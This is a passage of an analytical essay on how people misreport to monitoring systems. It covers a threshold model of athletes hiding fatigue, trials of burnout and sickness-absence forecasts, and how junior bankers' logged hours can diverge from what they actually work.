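f(y) − c(x, y),

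where f(y) is 1 if the rule accepts y and −1 if it rejects y, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x to y. Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, so people whom the rule would reject change their input if they can get accepted for a cost of less than 2. The organisation's aim is to make the decision that fits each person's original input.

Suppose a questionnaire asks players to rate their fatigue in whole numbers from 0 to 10. The coach wants to bench everyone whose true fatigue is 6 or more, and so benches everyone who reports 6 or more. Playing gives each player 2.5 units of benefit, and each point of misreporting subtracts 1 unit. That loss might represent guilt, fear of getting caught or the danger of playing tired.

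A player with a fatigue score of 6 loses 1 by reporting 5, and a player at 7 loses 2, so both hide their fatigue. A player at 8 would lose 3, which is more than playing is worth, and tells the truth. If an award or a bonus raised the value of playing to 4.5, players at 8 and 9 would hide their fatigue as well.

The coach can respond by lowering the threshold to 4. A player at 6 would then have to report 3, which costs too much.

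| True fatigue | Threshold of 6 | Threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Tells the truth and plays | Tells the truth and plays |
| 4 or 5 | Tells the truth and plays | Plays by reporting 3; sits out if honest |
| 6 or 7 | Plays by reporting 5; sits out if honest | Tells the truth and sits out |
| 8 to 10 | Tells the truth and sits out | Tells the truth and sits out |

The lower threshold catches everyone who is truly at 6 or more. But it also excludes players at 4 and 5, who are fit enough to play, unless they lie, so the rule is right in every case only if all of those players lie.

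The better threshold therefore depends on how many players are willing to lie. Suppose a squad has six players at 4, four at 5, four at 6 and two at 7, and a share s of the players at each level will lie if it lets them play. A threshold of 6 lets 6 × s tired players play, and a threshold of 4 benches 10 × (1 − s) fit ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, the lower threshold is better only when s is above 0.625. If playing a tired player is twice as bad as benching a fit one, s only has to be above about 0.45.

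Hiding fatigue also corrupts the data that analysts use to set the threshold. Suppose the true risk of injury is 4% at a fatigue level of 4, 5% at 5, 10% at 6 and 20% at 7, and the club benches players at any reported level where the risk is at least 10%. With honest reports, the threshold is 6. Now suppose every player who can avoid the bench by under-reporting does so, and ten players report 5. Four are really at 5, four at 6 and two at 7, so their average risk is 10% and the analysts lower the threshold to 5. Players at 5 and 6 then report 4, along with the players who are really at 4. The average risk in this group of 14 is 6%, so the analysts see no reason to lower the threshold again.

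This makes the threshold of 5 performatively stable, but four players at 6 are still on the field. A threshold of 4 would have benched them and, with everyone willing to lie, made no mistakes. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, and the two thresholds here show the same gap between a stable model and an optimal one.

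With a single fatigue scale, the club can find the best threshold by trying them all. Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for many other cases in which costs have a simple structure, but show that in general even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. They tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when their estimates of the spammers' costs were somewhat wrong. A coach would find an athlete's guilt much harder to estimate than a spammer's costs, which are mostly lost revenue.

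A club may not be able to keep its threshold secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is reliable, because rules leak and people can work them out from the decisions. A player who sat out after reporting 6 and played after reporting 5 can tell roughly where the threshold is. For baseline tests, explaining the purpose is enough to show athletes why a low score could help them, as one parent pointed out in *Navigating uncertainty*, a study of parents' views on concussion testing.

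The model assumes that people weigh benefits against drawbacks, and athletes may not. Baugh found no link between reporting injuries and a measure of how well players switch from fast, reactive thinking to deliberate reasoning. This is a reason not to take the model's exact numbers seriously, but it doesn't refute the model, since people can respond to incentives even when they react quickly.

### Faking an answer or getting some rest

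A player whose fatigue score is 6 but who wants to report a 5 can either lie or go to bed early and be a 5 by morning. The club wants monitoring to encourage rest rather than lying, but the questionnaire shows the same score in both cases.

Hardt and colleagues' model does not distinguish faking a measurement from changing what it measures, because it judges every decision by the person's original input, before they responded to the model. This makes sense for their example of parents who fill an attic with unread books to impress a school. It also makes sense for athletes who deliberately underperform on a baseline test, which does not improve their brain health. It makes less sense for fatigue, because a player who has recovered should play.

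Whether a player rests or lies depends on which is the smaller burden. Suppose each point of real recovery is a burden of 2, in missed evenings and lighter training. If lying is a burden of only 1 a point, the player at 6 lies. If the club can raise the burden of lying to 3 a point, the same player rests instead, because 2 is still less than the 2.5 that playing is worth. A player at 7 would need two points of recovery, a burden of 4, and so sits out. The threshold can stay at 6, and the players at 4 and 5 don't have to do anything.

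Deterring athletes from lying about fatigue is difficult because there is no definitive test of tiredness. Staff can compare questionnaire answers with data from GPS trackers, and one staff member told Duignan and colleagues that using both made manipulation very difficult. The same person had seen more players try to manipulate the GPS than the questionnaire. Heavier penalties may also backfire, as they did at the institute that Saw and colleagues studied.

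### Who reads the answers, and what they may do with them

Teams can instead make it less risky for athletes to answer honestly, for example by keeping their answers from the people who pick the team. One staff member in the Gaelic games study thought players were honest because they knew no major decisions would depend on their wellness scores. But some of the other staff used the scores to choose match squads, so they could not have truthfully given players the same assurance.

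Separating medical staff from selection has a limit even when everyone keeps to it. If a doctor reads the answers and rests a tired player, the player misses the game just as surely as if the coach had read them. If nobody acts on the answers, players can safely be honest, but the questionnaire prevents no injuries. (Workers who under-report their hours can face the same choice between an honest record and its consequences.)

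A milder response might solve this problem. In the example, if reporting 6 led to a lighter session and a loss of only 0.5 for the player, nobody would accept a loss of 1 to avoid it. One athlete told McCall and colleagues that he or she would probably play down a sore hamstring before a big game, but would be more open if staff discussed how to adapt the session. This approach works only for players who can still play safely.

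The 2017 labor agreement between the NBA and its players' union limited what teams could do with data from wearable tracking devices. Wearing a device was voluntary, and players could not wear one in games, as Sports Business Daily's *The Delicate Balance of Incorporating Player Tracking Data Into the NBA* (2017) explains. Teams could use the data for health, performance and on-court tactics, according to Sports Illustrated's *NBA teams banned from using wearables data in contract negotiations, player transactions* (2017). For any other purpose, such as contract talks, the data could not be "considered, used, discussed or referenced", according to the clause quoted in Mack's *NBA bans use of wearable device data in contract negotiations*. Vice reported that players would have full access to their own data and that a team could be fined up to $250,000 for breaking the rule.

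A new agreement replaced the 2017 agreement on July 1, 2023, and runs through the 2029–30 season, according to the NBPA's web page *Collective Bargaining Agreement (CBA)*. Fox Sports reports that under the new deal, players still can't wear the devices in games and teams need a player's consent to use them in practice. It adds that the league would like to allow them in games, while the union wants their use to be optional and the data rules revised. The wording of the ban on contract use and the size of the fine come from the earlier agreement, so the current terms may differ.

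The 2017 clause removed only some of a player's reasons to hide fatigue. It allowed tactical use of tracker data, so a coach could bench a player whose tracker showed that he was slowing down. The player would then have fewer minutes and points, which the team could cite in contract talks without mentioning the tracker. The clause also covered data from devices but not answers to questionnaires. It would not have helped an athlete who told McCall and colleagues that staff had used such answers against him at the end of a season by telling management that he was lazy and out of shape.

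## Trials of burnout and sickness-absence forecasts

Researchers usually identify burnout by asking people how they feel. Many use the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire about emotional exhaustion, depersonalization (becoming callous toward the people one works with) and a low sense of accomplishment. In *Smartwatch Use and Physician Well-Being*, Dyrbye, West and colleagues (2025) counted physicians as burned out if they scored at least 27 out of 54 for exhaustion or at least 10 out of 30 for depersonalization. However, no clinical cut-off is universally accepted, as Ayres, Quaye and colleagues (2026) note in *Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data*. They divided their own participants at the median, so each person's label depended partly on the other participants' scores.

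### Recognizing burnout and forecasting it

Ayres and colleagues gave smartwatches to clinicians at a children's hospital system in Kansas City and analysed 12 weeks of data from 41 of them. Their model distinguished clinicians with higher burnout from those with lower burnout with an AUC of 0.88. But the clinicians answered the burnout questionnaire during the same 12 weeks, so the model detected existing burnout. That could save people from filling in a questionnaire, but an employer couldn't use it to predict who will burn out next month.

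The AUC may also be too high. The researchers started with 756 measurements per person and kept the 122 that best distinguished the two groups. They seem to have done this before setting anyone aside for testing, in which case the test cases influenced the choice of measurements. The lower-burnout group had only nine clinicians, all from urgent care, and all 17 clinicians in hospital medicine were in the higher-burnout group. A model that only distinguished the two jobs by walking patterns could therefore reach an AUC of 0.77 without detecting burnout.

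*Predicting mental health–related sick leave using stress check data* describes a model that forecasts this leave from earlier personnel records and answers to Japan's workplace Stress Check questionnaire. Its AUC was 0.71 on the data used to develop it and 0.82 on validation data, compared with 0.63 for the Stress Check's usual "high-stress" label. Its average squared error in development was 0.0079, but this is low mostly because such leave is rare. If 0.8% of employees took it, forecasting 0.8% for everybody would give about the same error. These results don't show whether acting on the forecasts would prevent any leave.

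### A 48-hour forecast that triggers support

*Wearable Biosensor Monitoring, Machine Learning–Based Burnout Risk Prediction* (Zhang, 2026) reports a 16-week trial that randomized 218 full-time healthcare and knowledge workers in the United Kingdom to three groups. One group wore a device and received support when a model predicted burnout risk within the next 48 hours. Another only wore the device, and the third was a passive control group. The model used heart rate variability, skin conductance, skin temperature, movement, sleep and short questionnaires answered during the day.

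The model had an AUC of 0.78, a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.80. After 16 weeks, burnout had fallen more in the support group than in the passive control group (adjusted difference −0.48, which Zhang describes as a medium effect), but not significantly more than in the group that only wore the device.

The comparison with the wearable-only group tests the forecast, because that group had the device but not the forecast or the support it triggered. Compared with the passive controls, workers in the support group also wore a device, got more attention from researchers and had more reason to think about their sleep, any of which might lower a burnout score even without a forecast.

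Dyrbye and colleagues' trial suggests that a smartwatch might help even without a forecast. They randomly assigned 184 physicians to receive a watch immediately or six months later. According to Mayo Clinic, whose physicians took part, participants could see their data in an app but got no prompts to act on it. After six months, 41.2% of physicians with a watch were burned out, compared with 50.5% of those still waiting, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). After adjustment for earlier burnout, working hours and other characteristics, the odds of burnout were 54% lower with a watch, but the confidence interval ran from 1% to 79% lower. Mayo Clinic's news page misreports this as 54% of the physicians seeing a reduction. At three months, physicians with a watch already had higher resilience scores, but burnout did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that watches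 reduce burnout, but it is enough to make a control group without watches a poor comparison when testing a forecast based on watch data.

Zhang's trial was probably too small to detect a modest benefit from the forecast. If its three groups were equal in size, each had about 73 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. If the forecast and support together added 0.25 standard deviations to the effect of the device, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 250 people in each group.

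Even a clear advantage over the wearable-only group would not have proved that the predictions were useful, because the support might have worked equally well at any time. Researchers could test this by giving another group the same amount of support at random times. Zhang reports that prediction accuracy and engagement with the support jointly mediated the effect on burnout, meaning that they statistically accounted for some of it. But the trial randomized neither of them, and workers who engage with support may already be starting to feel better.

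The forecast would also produce many false alarms. Suppose burnout risk begins in 10% of the 48-hour periods. Out of 1,000 periods, the model would correctly flag 74 of the 100 in which risk begins and wrongly flag 180 of the other 900, so about 71% of its alarms (180 of 254) would be false. A rate of 10% may well be too high, since it implies five or six onsets per worker in 16 weeks. With one onset per worker, 94% of the alarms would be false, about 11 per worker. False alarms matter little if they lead to a suggestion to take a walk, but much more if they lead to a call from a manager.

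Some of those alarms might look false only because the support prevented the burnout they predicted. The wearable-only group could serve as a holdout group to test this, but Zhang's abstract includes a single set of accuracy figures without identifying which groups they come from. It also omits the size of the difference in burnout between the support and wearable-only groups.

Zhang submitted the paper to *JMIR Formative Research* in May 2026, and open peer review ended on July 13. No published version seems to have appeared since. The abstract gives a registration number, ISRCTN14832991, but searches for it do not return the registry record, which would show whether the analysis followed the original plan.

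### Early help for people likely to be absent

Sickness-absence trials have a more objective outcome than burnout trials because researchers can count days in official records. Dutch employers have a strong reason to care about absence because they generally have to pay at least 70% of an absent employee's salary for two years, according to *Exploring expected and perceived facilitators and barriers of an indicated prevention strategy*.

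In *Structured early consultation with the occupational physician reduces sickness absence*, Kant, Jansen and colleagues (2008) used a 34-item questionnaire to find office workers at high risk of an absence of more than 28 days. They randomly assigned 299 of these workers to an early consultation with an occupational physician or to usual care. Over the next year, the consultation group was absent for an average of 19.0 days, compared with 31.1 days for the usual-care group.

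Komulainen (2019) points out in *Structured occupational physician consultation* that this difference was not significant until the researchers excluded 21 people from the consultation group who did not meet the criteria for early intervention. Excluding people from only one group partly undoes the randomization. If those 21 had been absent for an average of 60 days, including them would have raised the group's average from 19 to about 25 days.

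A longer follow-up gives better evidence. In *Efficacy of an indicated prevention strategy on sickness absence*, Klasen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021) analysed 263 of the participants according to their original groups. Over five years, 35% of the consultation group and 50% of the usual-care group had a long absence. The adjusted rate of first long absences was 39% lower in the consultation group (confidence interval 10% to 59%).

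Klasen and colleagues also followed up a second trial, in which flagged employees with depressive complaints received at least seven sessions with a psychologist. After one year, they had been absent for about 23 days fewer than the control group. *Prevention of long-term sickness absence and major depression* (2011) had called the treatment effective based on early results. After five years, the treated employees still at the company had been absent for 27 days more than the remaining controls, though this difference was not significant. The comparison is hard to interpret because only 33 of the 70 controls were still at the company, compared with 47 of the 69 treated employees. If the sessions helped people in poor health keep their jobs, this would have raised the treated group's recorded absence.

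For *The effectiveness of two occupational health intervention programmes in reducing sickness absence* (2007), Taimela, Malmivaara and colleagues used a health questionnaire to sort 1,341 employees in Finland, mostly men in construction and maintenance, into three risk groups. They invited half of the high-risk group to a consultation with an occupational nurse, joined by a physician if necessary. They invited half of the intermediate-risk group to call a medical advice line, and only 21% of those invited did so.

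*Does early identification of work-related stress, combined with feedback at GP-consultation, prevent* (Holmgren, Hensing and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of whether giving doctors information about risk is enough. The researchers randomly assigned family doctors at seven Swedish health centers to two groups. One group had two hours of training and received patients' answers to a work-stress questionnaire before each appointment. The other group practiced as usual, and their patients filled in the questionnaire after the appointment.

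| Trial | What one group received | Days absent with it | Days absent without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant and colleagues | Early consultation | 19.0 | 31.1 |
| Taimela and colleagues, high risk | Invitation to a consultation | 19.3 | 29.9 |
| Taimela and colleagues, intermediate risk | Invitation to call an advice line | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Holmgren and colleagues | Doctor sees and discusses stress answers | 39.0 | 45.1 |

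The Swedish difference was not significant (p = 0.63), and the trial counted only absences of at least 14 days. In *Improved recording of work relatedness during patient consultations*, Finnish researchers gave some occupational health units training and electronic reminders about patients at risk of work disability, and also found no significant difference in absence. To reduce absence, a forecast probably needs to lead to more definite action than informing a doctor, although four trials in different health systems can't establish that.

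Taimela and colleagues' high-risk trial also shows that simpler measures can mislead. Absence in the control group rose from 17.9 days in the year before the trial to 29.9 in the year after, while absence in the group invited to a consultation barely changed, from 19.7 days to 19.3. A before-and-after comparison of the invited group alone would have suggested that the invitation did nothing. The intervention also made the risk classification look slightly less accurate. High-risk employees accounted for 62% of all absence days during the follow-up, but would have accounted for about 67% if they had all been absent as much as the controls.

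### Testing the help or testing the choice of people

Kant et al. and Taimela et al. randomized people already flagged by a questionnaire. Their trials can show whether help works for those people, but not whether the questionnaire identified the people who would benefit most. That depends on uplift, the change the help causes. An employee at high risk of absence from chronic illness may gain nothing from a consultation, while a colleague at lower risk may benefit from something as simple as a different chair.

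Absence data set an upper limit on uplift, because an intervention can't prevent more days of absence than would have occurred without it. Low-risk employees in the Finnish study missed an average of 6.1 days, so no intervention could have prevented more than that on average. The consultation prevented about 11 days of absence per high-risk employee, and if that estimate is right, offering it to them was better than offering it to the low-risk group. But the confidence interval runs from 1 to 20 days, and the limit doesn't show which high-risk employees benefited.

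Comparing the two Finnish trials doesn't show whether the effect of help depends on employees' risk, because the high-risk and intermediate-risk groups were offered different kinds of help. *Preventing Pain and Stress-Related Ill-Health in Employees* found no effect from a communication program for employees who had not been selected for high psychosocial risk. An earlier trial of a similar program had succeeded, so selection might matter. But participants in the later trial had more varied health problems, and the pandemic disrupted it.

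A direct test would offer the same help to random halves of both the flagged and the unflagged employees and compare the effects. Testing the whole program would require randomizing employees before sending them a questionnaire, as Taimela and colleagues acknowledge, and would need many more people. Saving 11 days for each of 418 high-risk employees averages about 1.5 days across the 3,115 employees who were sent the questionnaire. Absence varies so much that detecting a difference that small would take 6,000 to 7,000 people in each group.

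### AI-selected support for nurses

Two South Korean trials used AI to choose the kind of support, rather than who received it. Nurses used an app with four programs: mindfulness meditation, reflective writing, laughter therapy, and acceptance and commitment therapy. According to *Development of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tailored Mobile Intervention for Nurse Burnout*, the AI recommends a two-week program based on similar earlier users, then chooses another from the remaining three.

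Baek and Cha (2025), in *AI-Assisted Tailored Intervention for Nurse Burnout*, randomized 120 nurses to programs picked by an AI, programs they picked themselves, or online information. The first two groups had access to the same programs, so comparing them tests the AI's selection. Patient-related and personal burnout fell most in the AI group, but stress responses fell most among nurses who chose their own programs. The evidence that the AI chose better than the nurses is promising but limited, because each group had 40 nurses and follow-up lasted only four weeks.

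Kim, Cha and Baek (2026), in *Alleviating Nurse Burnout With an Artificial Intelligence–Selected Mobile Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Intervention*, randomized 162 nurses to AI-selected programs or to written information on a blog. The trial had no group that chose its own programs, so any benefit could come from the programs themselves rather than from the AI's selection. The average burnout score fell by 7.7 points out of 100 in the AI group and stayed the same in the blog group, but the difference between the groups' changes over time fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The analysis also excluded 37 nurses who had incomplete data or unusual scores, and the AI group started with more job stress, which gave it more room to improve.

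Another concern is that, after the first program, the researchers added a nurse's data to the AI's training set only if her worst type of burnout had fallen by at least 50 points. Suppose program A produces such a fall in two of ten nurses and program B in five of 100. The training data would contain two successes for A and five for B, although A works four times as often. A fall of 50 points is also most likely for nurses who started with extreme scores, some of which would have fallen without any program.

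### When measurement changes the answer

Measuring people can change how they behave. A physician who sees that she slept for five hours may go to bed earlier the next night. Mason (2025) reports in *Can Wearing a Smartwatch Combat Burnout?* that it is unclear which behaviors, if any, changed in Dyrbye and colleagues' trial. Researchers can separate the effect of wearing a sensor from the effect of seeing its data by showing people the data only part of the time. In a trial of health-center staff listed by Veeva, one group can see its sensor data for 21 days but not for the next 21. Habits learned in the first three weeks may persist, which would make the effect of seeing the data look smaller than it is.

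Holmgren and colleagues suggest that filling in the work-stress questionnaire may itself have influenced how patients in the control group later thought and acted. If it prompted them to deal with stress at work, it would have made the two groups more alike and hidden some of the benefit of discussing the answers with a doctor.

Measurement can also change people's answers without changing how they feel. *Efficacy of Individual-Level Interventions to Mitigate the Risk for Burnout* (2025), a review of 99 trials in healthcare workers, warns that most participants knew which treatment they were getting and that most outcomes were subjective. Someone who has just received a free watch or six weeks of coaching may feel that it should have helped. A one-point change can move a person across a cut-off, since a physician who scores 27 for exhaustion counts as burned out and one who scores 26 may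 not. In Dyrbye and colleagues' trial, the unadjusted difference in burnout was about eight physicians, and average exhaustion scores did not differ significantly.

Workers who think their employer is watching have a further reason to give reassuring answers. Suppose 40 of 100 workers are burned out in a monitored group and 40 of 100 in a control group. If one in five burned-out workers in the monitored group hides it, the questionnaire will show 32% burnout there and 40% in the control group, although the program has helped nobody. If workers in both groups hide it equally often, both figures will be too low but the comparison will still be fair. This is another reason to give more weight to Zhang's comparison with the wearable-only group, whose members also knew that a device was recording them.

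If exhausted workers falsely say they are fine, a model trained on their answers learns to treat their heart rate and sleep patterns as signs of good health. It will then fail to flag other workers with similar patterns, and analysts will not see the problem in its AUC if they calculate it from similarly dishonest answers.

Absence records are harder to distort than questionnaires, but they can still change because employees know their employer considers them at risk. (Logged working hours have a similar weakness when a bank caps them.) An employee who receives a letter about a high risk of absence might come to work ill. That could explain some of the difference over one year, but it is unlikely to explain fewer long absences over five.

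Some employees avoid being measured. Duijts, Kant and Swaen (2007, *Advantages and disadvantages of an objective selection process for early intervention*) sent a screening questionnaire to 8,603 employees at two Dutch universities and a healthcare center. Of the 3,617 who answered, 335 were at risk. After exclusions and refusals, the researchers randomized 151 people, and only 51 began the coaching. Of the at-risk employees who gave reasons for not returning a second questionnaire, about one in eight cited fear of the consequences, and the same share did not want their supervisor involved. The coaching included two meetings with the supervisor.

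## Bankers' working hours and the monitoring meant to limit them

Investment banks look for overwork by tracking how many hours junior bankers work each week, a simpler measure than a burnout score. Juniors have traditionally recorded these hours themselves. When a high total can lead to enforced rest, they and their managers have reasons to keep the recorded hours low.

### From an 80-hour limit to computer logs

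JPMorgan Chase had tracked junior bankers' hours for years before it limited them to 80 a week in August 2024, according to Axios' *How JPMorgan, Bank of America want to limit long hours* (2024). That May, Leo Lukenas, a 35-year-old associate at Bank of America, had died after reportedly working weeks of more than 100 hours. The coroner's report did not connect his death to his workload, according to Burleigh's *JPMorgan has started monitoring the keystrokes, video calls, and meetings* (2026), but the death drew attention to junior bankers' hours.

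JPMorgan's new 80-hour limit still allows a long week. Royle (2024), in *JPMorgan just capped junior bankers' hours*, gives the example of working six days from about 8:30 a.m. to 10 p.m., with short breaks for meals. The bank already had a "pencils down" period from Friday evening to Saturday noon and guaranteed one full weekend off every three months. The new limit exempts some work, and Levine (2024), in *Matt Levine's Money Stuff*, summed up the standard as "80 hours a week, unless you need to work more". The exemptions include live deals, when juniors tend to work longest.

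Some junior bankers were recording false hours before the limit existed. For *Stressed-out junior bankers have chest pains at the office*, Doherty (2024) spoke to two Bank of America trainees who under-reported their hours to stay below 100, because going over could prompt a call from human resources and cause trouble for their managers. A junior at JPMorgan and another at UBS inflated their hours so that their bosses would leave them some free time.

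Most of the evidence of under-reporting at JPMorgan comes from the bank itself. In September 2024, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that some juniors claimed more hours than they worked and others claimed fewer "as they want to get more work" (Basar, 2024, *JPMorgan Bonuses to be Linked to Monitoring of Junior Workload*). He did not give figures for either group.

In March 2026, news outlets reported that JPMorgan was piloting a check on junior bankers' time sheets. Each week, the juniors get a report that compares the hours they claimed with an estimate based on their video calls, keystrokes and scheduled meetings. According to FStech's *JPMorgan piloting monitoring software for junior bankers' working hours*, the bank said it wanted to stop staff from under-reporting their hours to avoid having to rest. The bank plans to extend the program across its investment bank, according to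 a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *JPMorgan Starts Monitoring Investment Banker Screen Time To Prevent Burnout* (2026).

The pilot estimates how much someone has worked, and the bank uses that estimate as a warning sign. The 80-hour limit works much like a threshold on a risk score, because crossing it is supposed to trigger a response. But the pilot is not a published burnout model and doesn't estimate anyone's probability of burning out, so there is no AUC or calibration to check.

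### Whether the data can affect pay

Burleigh, Bloomberg and Shibu (2026) all report that JPMorgan will not use the pilot to evaluate juniors. Shibu, in *JPMorgan Is Monitoring Every Keystroke Junior Investment Bankers Make*, specifically reports that it will not be used in performance reviews. The bank's own quoted statement is vaguer, describing the tool as "about awareness — not enforcement".

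In 2024, Dimon said of anyone violating the bank's new workload rules, "It will be in your bonus." He was probably talking about senior bankers' pay, because he had just described investment bankers who travel all week and hand out assignments when they return, so that juniors have to work all weekend. The bank can penalize senior bankers and still keep the pilot out of juniors' reviews. It remains unsettled whether the bank could use the pilot's data as evidence against a senior banker whose juniors keep exceeding the limit.

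A junior banker could also lose money without anyone formally evaluating the data. If a high estimate leads a manager to take her off a deal, she will have less to show when the bank decides bonuses. She also may not believe the bank's assurance. JPMorgan introduced a system to collect data on employees' activity in 2020, and getAbstract's *Inside the little known tool that gives JPMorgan Chase the power* describes the suspicion it caused among staff.

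### Who gains from a low number

Reporting low hours helps analysts, the most junior bankers, to keep interesting work. FStech reports fears that juniors under-report to avoid losing their place on a deal or missing the next one. Reputation matters too. One junior told Doherty that he kept working through chest pain because everyone else on his team worked the same hours and he didn't want to look like the one who couldn't cope.

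The supervising banker wants the work finished without questions from human resources. Roy Wang, a former junior at Bank of America in Tokyo, carefully logged his overtime until human resources told his bosses that he was working too much. According to Financial News' *How Bank of America ignores its own rules to prevent dangerous workloads*, a manager then told him to report only as many hours as the rules allowed, and he kept working at least one all-nighter a week. In the earlier model of athletes who hide fatigue, lying has a downside for the person who lies, and a manager who asks for the lie makes that downside much smaller.

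Banks also employ "staffers", deputy managers who assign work to juniors and are supposed to protect them from overwork. Several juniors told Doherty that their staffers cared more about impressing senior bankers. Refusing a senior banker can be unpleasant. A managing director at Citigroup replied "I am so disappointed in you" when a staffer said that everybody was too busy.

Low reported hours let the firm take on more deals without hiring and suggest that its limit is working. But the firm also needs accurate hours to distribute assignments, keep juniors healthy and avoid another scandal. In August 2024, Bank of America asked juniors to report managers who told them to misstate their hours (Confino, 2024, *Bank of America tells junior execs to blow the whistle*). It then required them to log their hours daily, name the senior bankers supervising each deal and rate their capacity for more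 work from 1 to 4 (Rogelberg, 2024, *Bank of America is making it harder for junior bankers to lie*). The bank could use those names to find the managers who overwork juniors most, but that gives those managers another reason to want juniors to report low hours.

Misreporting hours can also change how much analysts actually work. Suppose two analysts each work 80 hours a week, but the first records 70 and the second records 90. The staffer gives the next ten hours of work to the first analyst, who seems to have time for it. She now works 90 hours, while the second analyst still works 80. If both keep misreporting by the same amount, their time sheets will show 80 and 90 hours respectively. The staffer will still think the first analyst is less busy, and will probably give her the next assignment as well. An estimate that someone has spare time is self-defeating if it causes a manager to fill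 that time.

### Under-reporting by medical residents

There is better data on under-reporting among doctors in training than among bankers. In the United States, residents must average fewer than 80 hours a week over four weeks, and their training programs risk citations and penalties for violations, according to *Automating Measurement of Trainee Work Hours*. The resident and the program can therefore both benefit when reported hours are low, as can the analyst and the supervising banker.

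Dziorny, Orenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Pediatric trainees systematically under-report duty hour violations*, compared the violations that residents reported with those in the logs of the hospital's electronic records. The comparison covered 603 resident-blocks, each representing one resident during one period of training. In 222 blocks (36.8%), the logs contained more violations than the resident had reported.

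That figure does not show how many hours went unreported, or whether residents left them out on purpose. A tired doctor can forget when a shift ended. The logs can also be wrong, since a resident who finishes notes at home leaves a different trace from one who stays on the ward talking to a family. Still, the logs are a useful check because hospitals keep them to document patient care, and residents had little reason to alter them. JPMorgan's computer data lose some of this advantage once junior bankers know the bank is using the data to check their hours.

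### When the computer log becomes the measure

Estimating working hours from computer activity requires a rule for gaps in that activity. Suppose a banker stops typing at 9:00, marks up a printed draft for 40 minutes and then starts typing again. If the software treats any gap longer than ten minutes as idle time, it will miss those 40 minutes of work. If it counts gaps of up to an hour as work, it will include them, but it will also include a 40-minute dinner. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* found that estimates of time spent on the records system held steady for cutoffs between five and ten minutes. This suggests that small changes to the cutoff matter little, but time on one computer system is only part of a working day. News reports on JPMorgan's pilot don't explain how it handles gaps or scheduled meetings that a banker skips.

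A junior who wants a lower estimate can work where the software doesn't monitor them, such as on paper, a personal phone or a home computer. Work also went unrecorded on Bank of America's old time sheets. In one case cited by eFinancialCareers' *Morning Coffee*, human resources gave an associate a day off, and the associate's boss said to work anyway without recording it. A computer log would include that work only if the associate used a monitored device. Juniors may also work more slowly on paper or at home, and client documents may end up on devices that the bank can't secure.

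A junior who wants a higher estimate can fake activity with cheap devices, easily bought online, that move a mouse or press keys. In May 2024, Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees from its wealth- and investment-management unit. The reason given in regulatory disclosures, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for 'Simulation of Keyboard Activity'* (2024), was "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". The disclosures don't specify how the employees did this, for how long, or whether they were at home (Pringle, *Wells Fargo has fired a bunch of employees*, 2024).

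The Wells Fargo employees wanted to look busier than they were, while a JPMorgan analyst who fears enforced rest wants to look less busy. The case is evidence that bank employees will fake computer activity, but not that juniors will hide real work from a log. The Wells Fargo employees more closely resemble the JPMorgan junior who inflated hours to protect some free time, and who could now use a device that fakes activity to support the claim. Hiding work requires no device, so it may be harder to detect.

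### Less overwork, or less recorded overwork

The pilot's own data can't show whether it has worked. A junior banker might work 95 hours a week, all on a monitored computer, but record only 79. If her time sheet and the computer estimate match after several weekly reports, there are at least three possible explanations.

| Situation | Time sheet | Computer estimate | Hours really worked |
|---|---|---|---|
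| Before the reports | 79 | 95 | 95 |
| She works less | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| She moves 16 hours of work off the system | 79 | 79 | 95 |
| She starts reporting honestly | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The second and third rows look identical to the bank, although the junior is much better off in one of them. In the last row, the pilot has achieved its stated aim of accurate reporting, so the 16-hour rise in her recorded hours is not a failure. What happens to her next depends on whether anybody reduces her workload.

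To distinguish these cases, the bank needs a measure of hours that juniors and managers have little reason to distort, such as an anonymous survey run by an outside organization. Briefly's *How Wall Street tries to keep junior hours in check* summarizes data from the recruiting firm Odyssey Search Partners, which show that juniors worked as much in 2025 as in 2022, averaging 81 hours a week at the largest banks. This suggests that the limits of 2024 made little difference to typical hours. But the data don't report JPMorgan separately, and an average can stay almost the same even when the longest weeks get much shorter. If 5% of juniors went from 100 hours to 80, the average would fall by only one hour. A survey should therefore also count how many juniors work more than 80 or 100 hours a week.

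Another option is to record hours without relying on computer activity. *Automatic Work-Hours Recorder for Medical Staff (Staff Hours)* describes a phone app that recorded an average of 60.4 hours a week for resident physicians, who were scheduled for 52.3. The difference reflects work beyond the schedule, not dishonesty. A bank could ask volunteers to use a similar app and send the results only to outside researchers, though juniors who already feel watched might refuse.

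The bank can also check recorded hours against the work produced. If a presentation has 20 pages when a junior logs off at 10 p.m. and 45 when she logs on the next morning, somebody has worked on it overnight. Over a longer period, the bank could compare the number of deals and pitches with the number of juniors. If hours fell, juniors must have done less work, done it faster or shared it with more people. If recorded hours fell by a fifth while the same number of juniors produced the same work with the same tools, unrecorded work would be the more likely explanation.

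JPMorgan plans to expand the pilot, so it could randomly choose which teams start first and give every team the same anonymous survey. As in sport, randomizing individuals would work less well, here because a staffer who relieves one junior may pass the work to another. If weekly hours have a standard deviation of 15 hours, detecting a five-hour reduction would take at least 140 juniors in each group. It would also be useful to measure sickness absence and resignations, as in the burnout trials, though these would probably take longer to change.

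## Resignation forecasts and the choice of whom to retain

Resignations are easier to count than exhaustion or unrecorded hours. An employer knows who left and when, and can search its records for what those people had in common. But the value of a resignation forecast depends mostly on whether someone who got a raise and stayed would have left without it, and the employer can't observe that.

### IBM and Royal Berkshire

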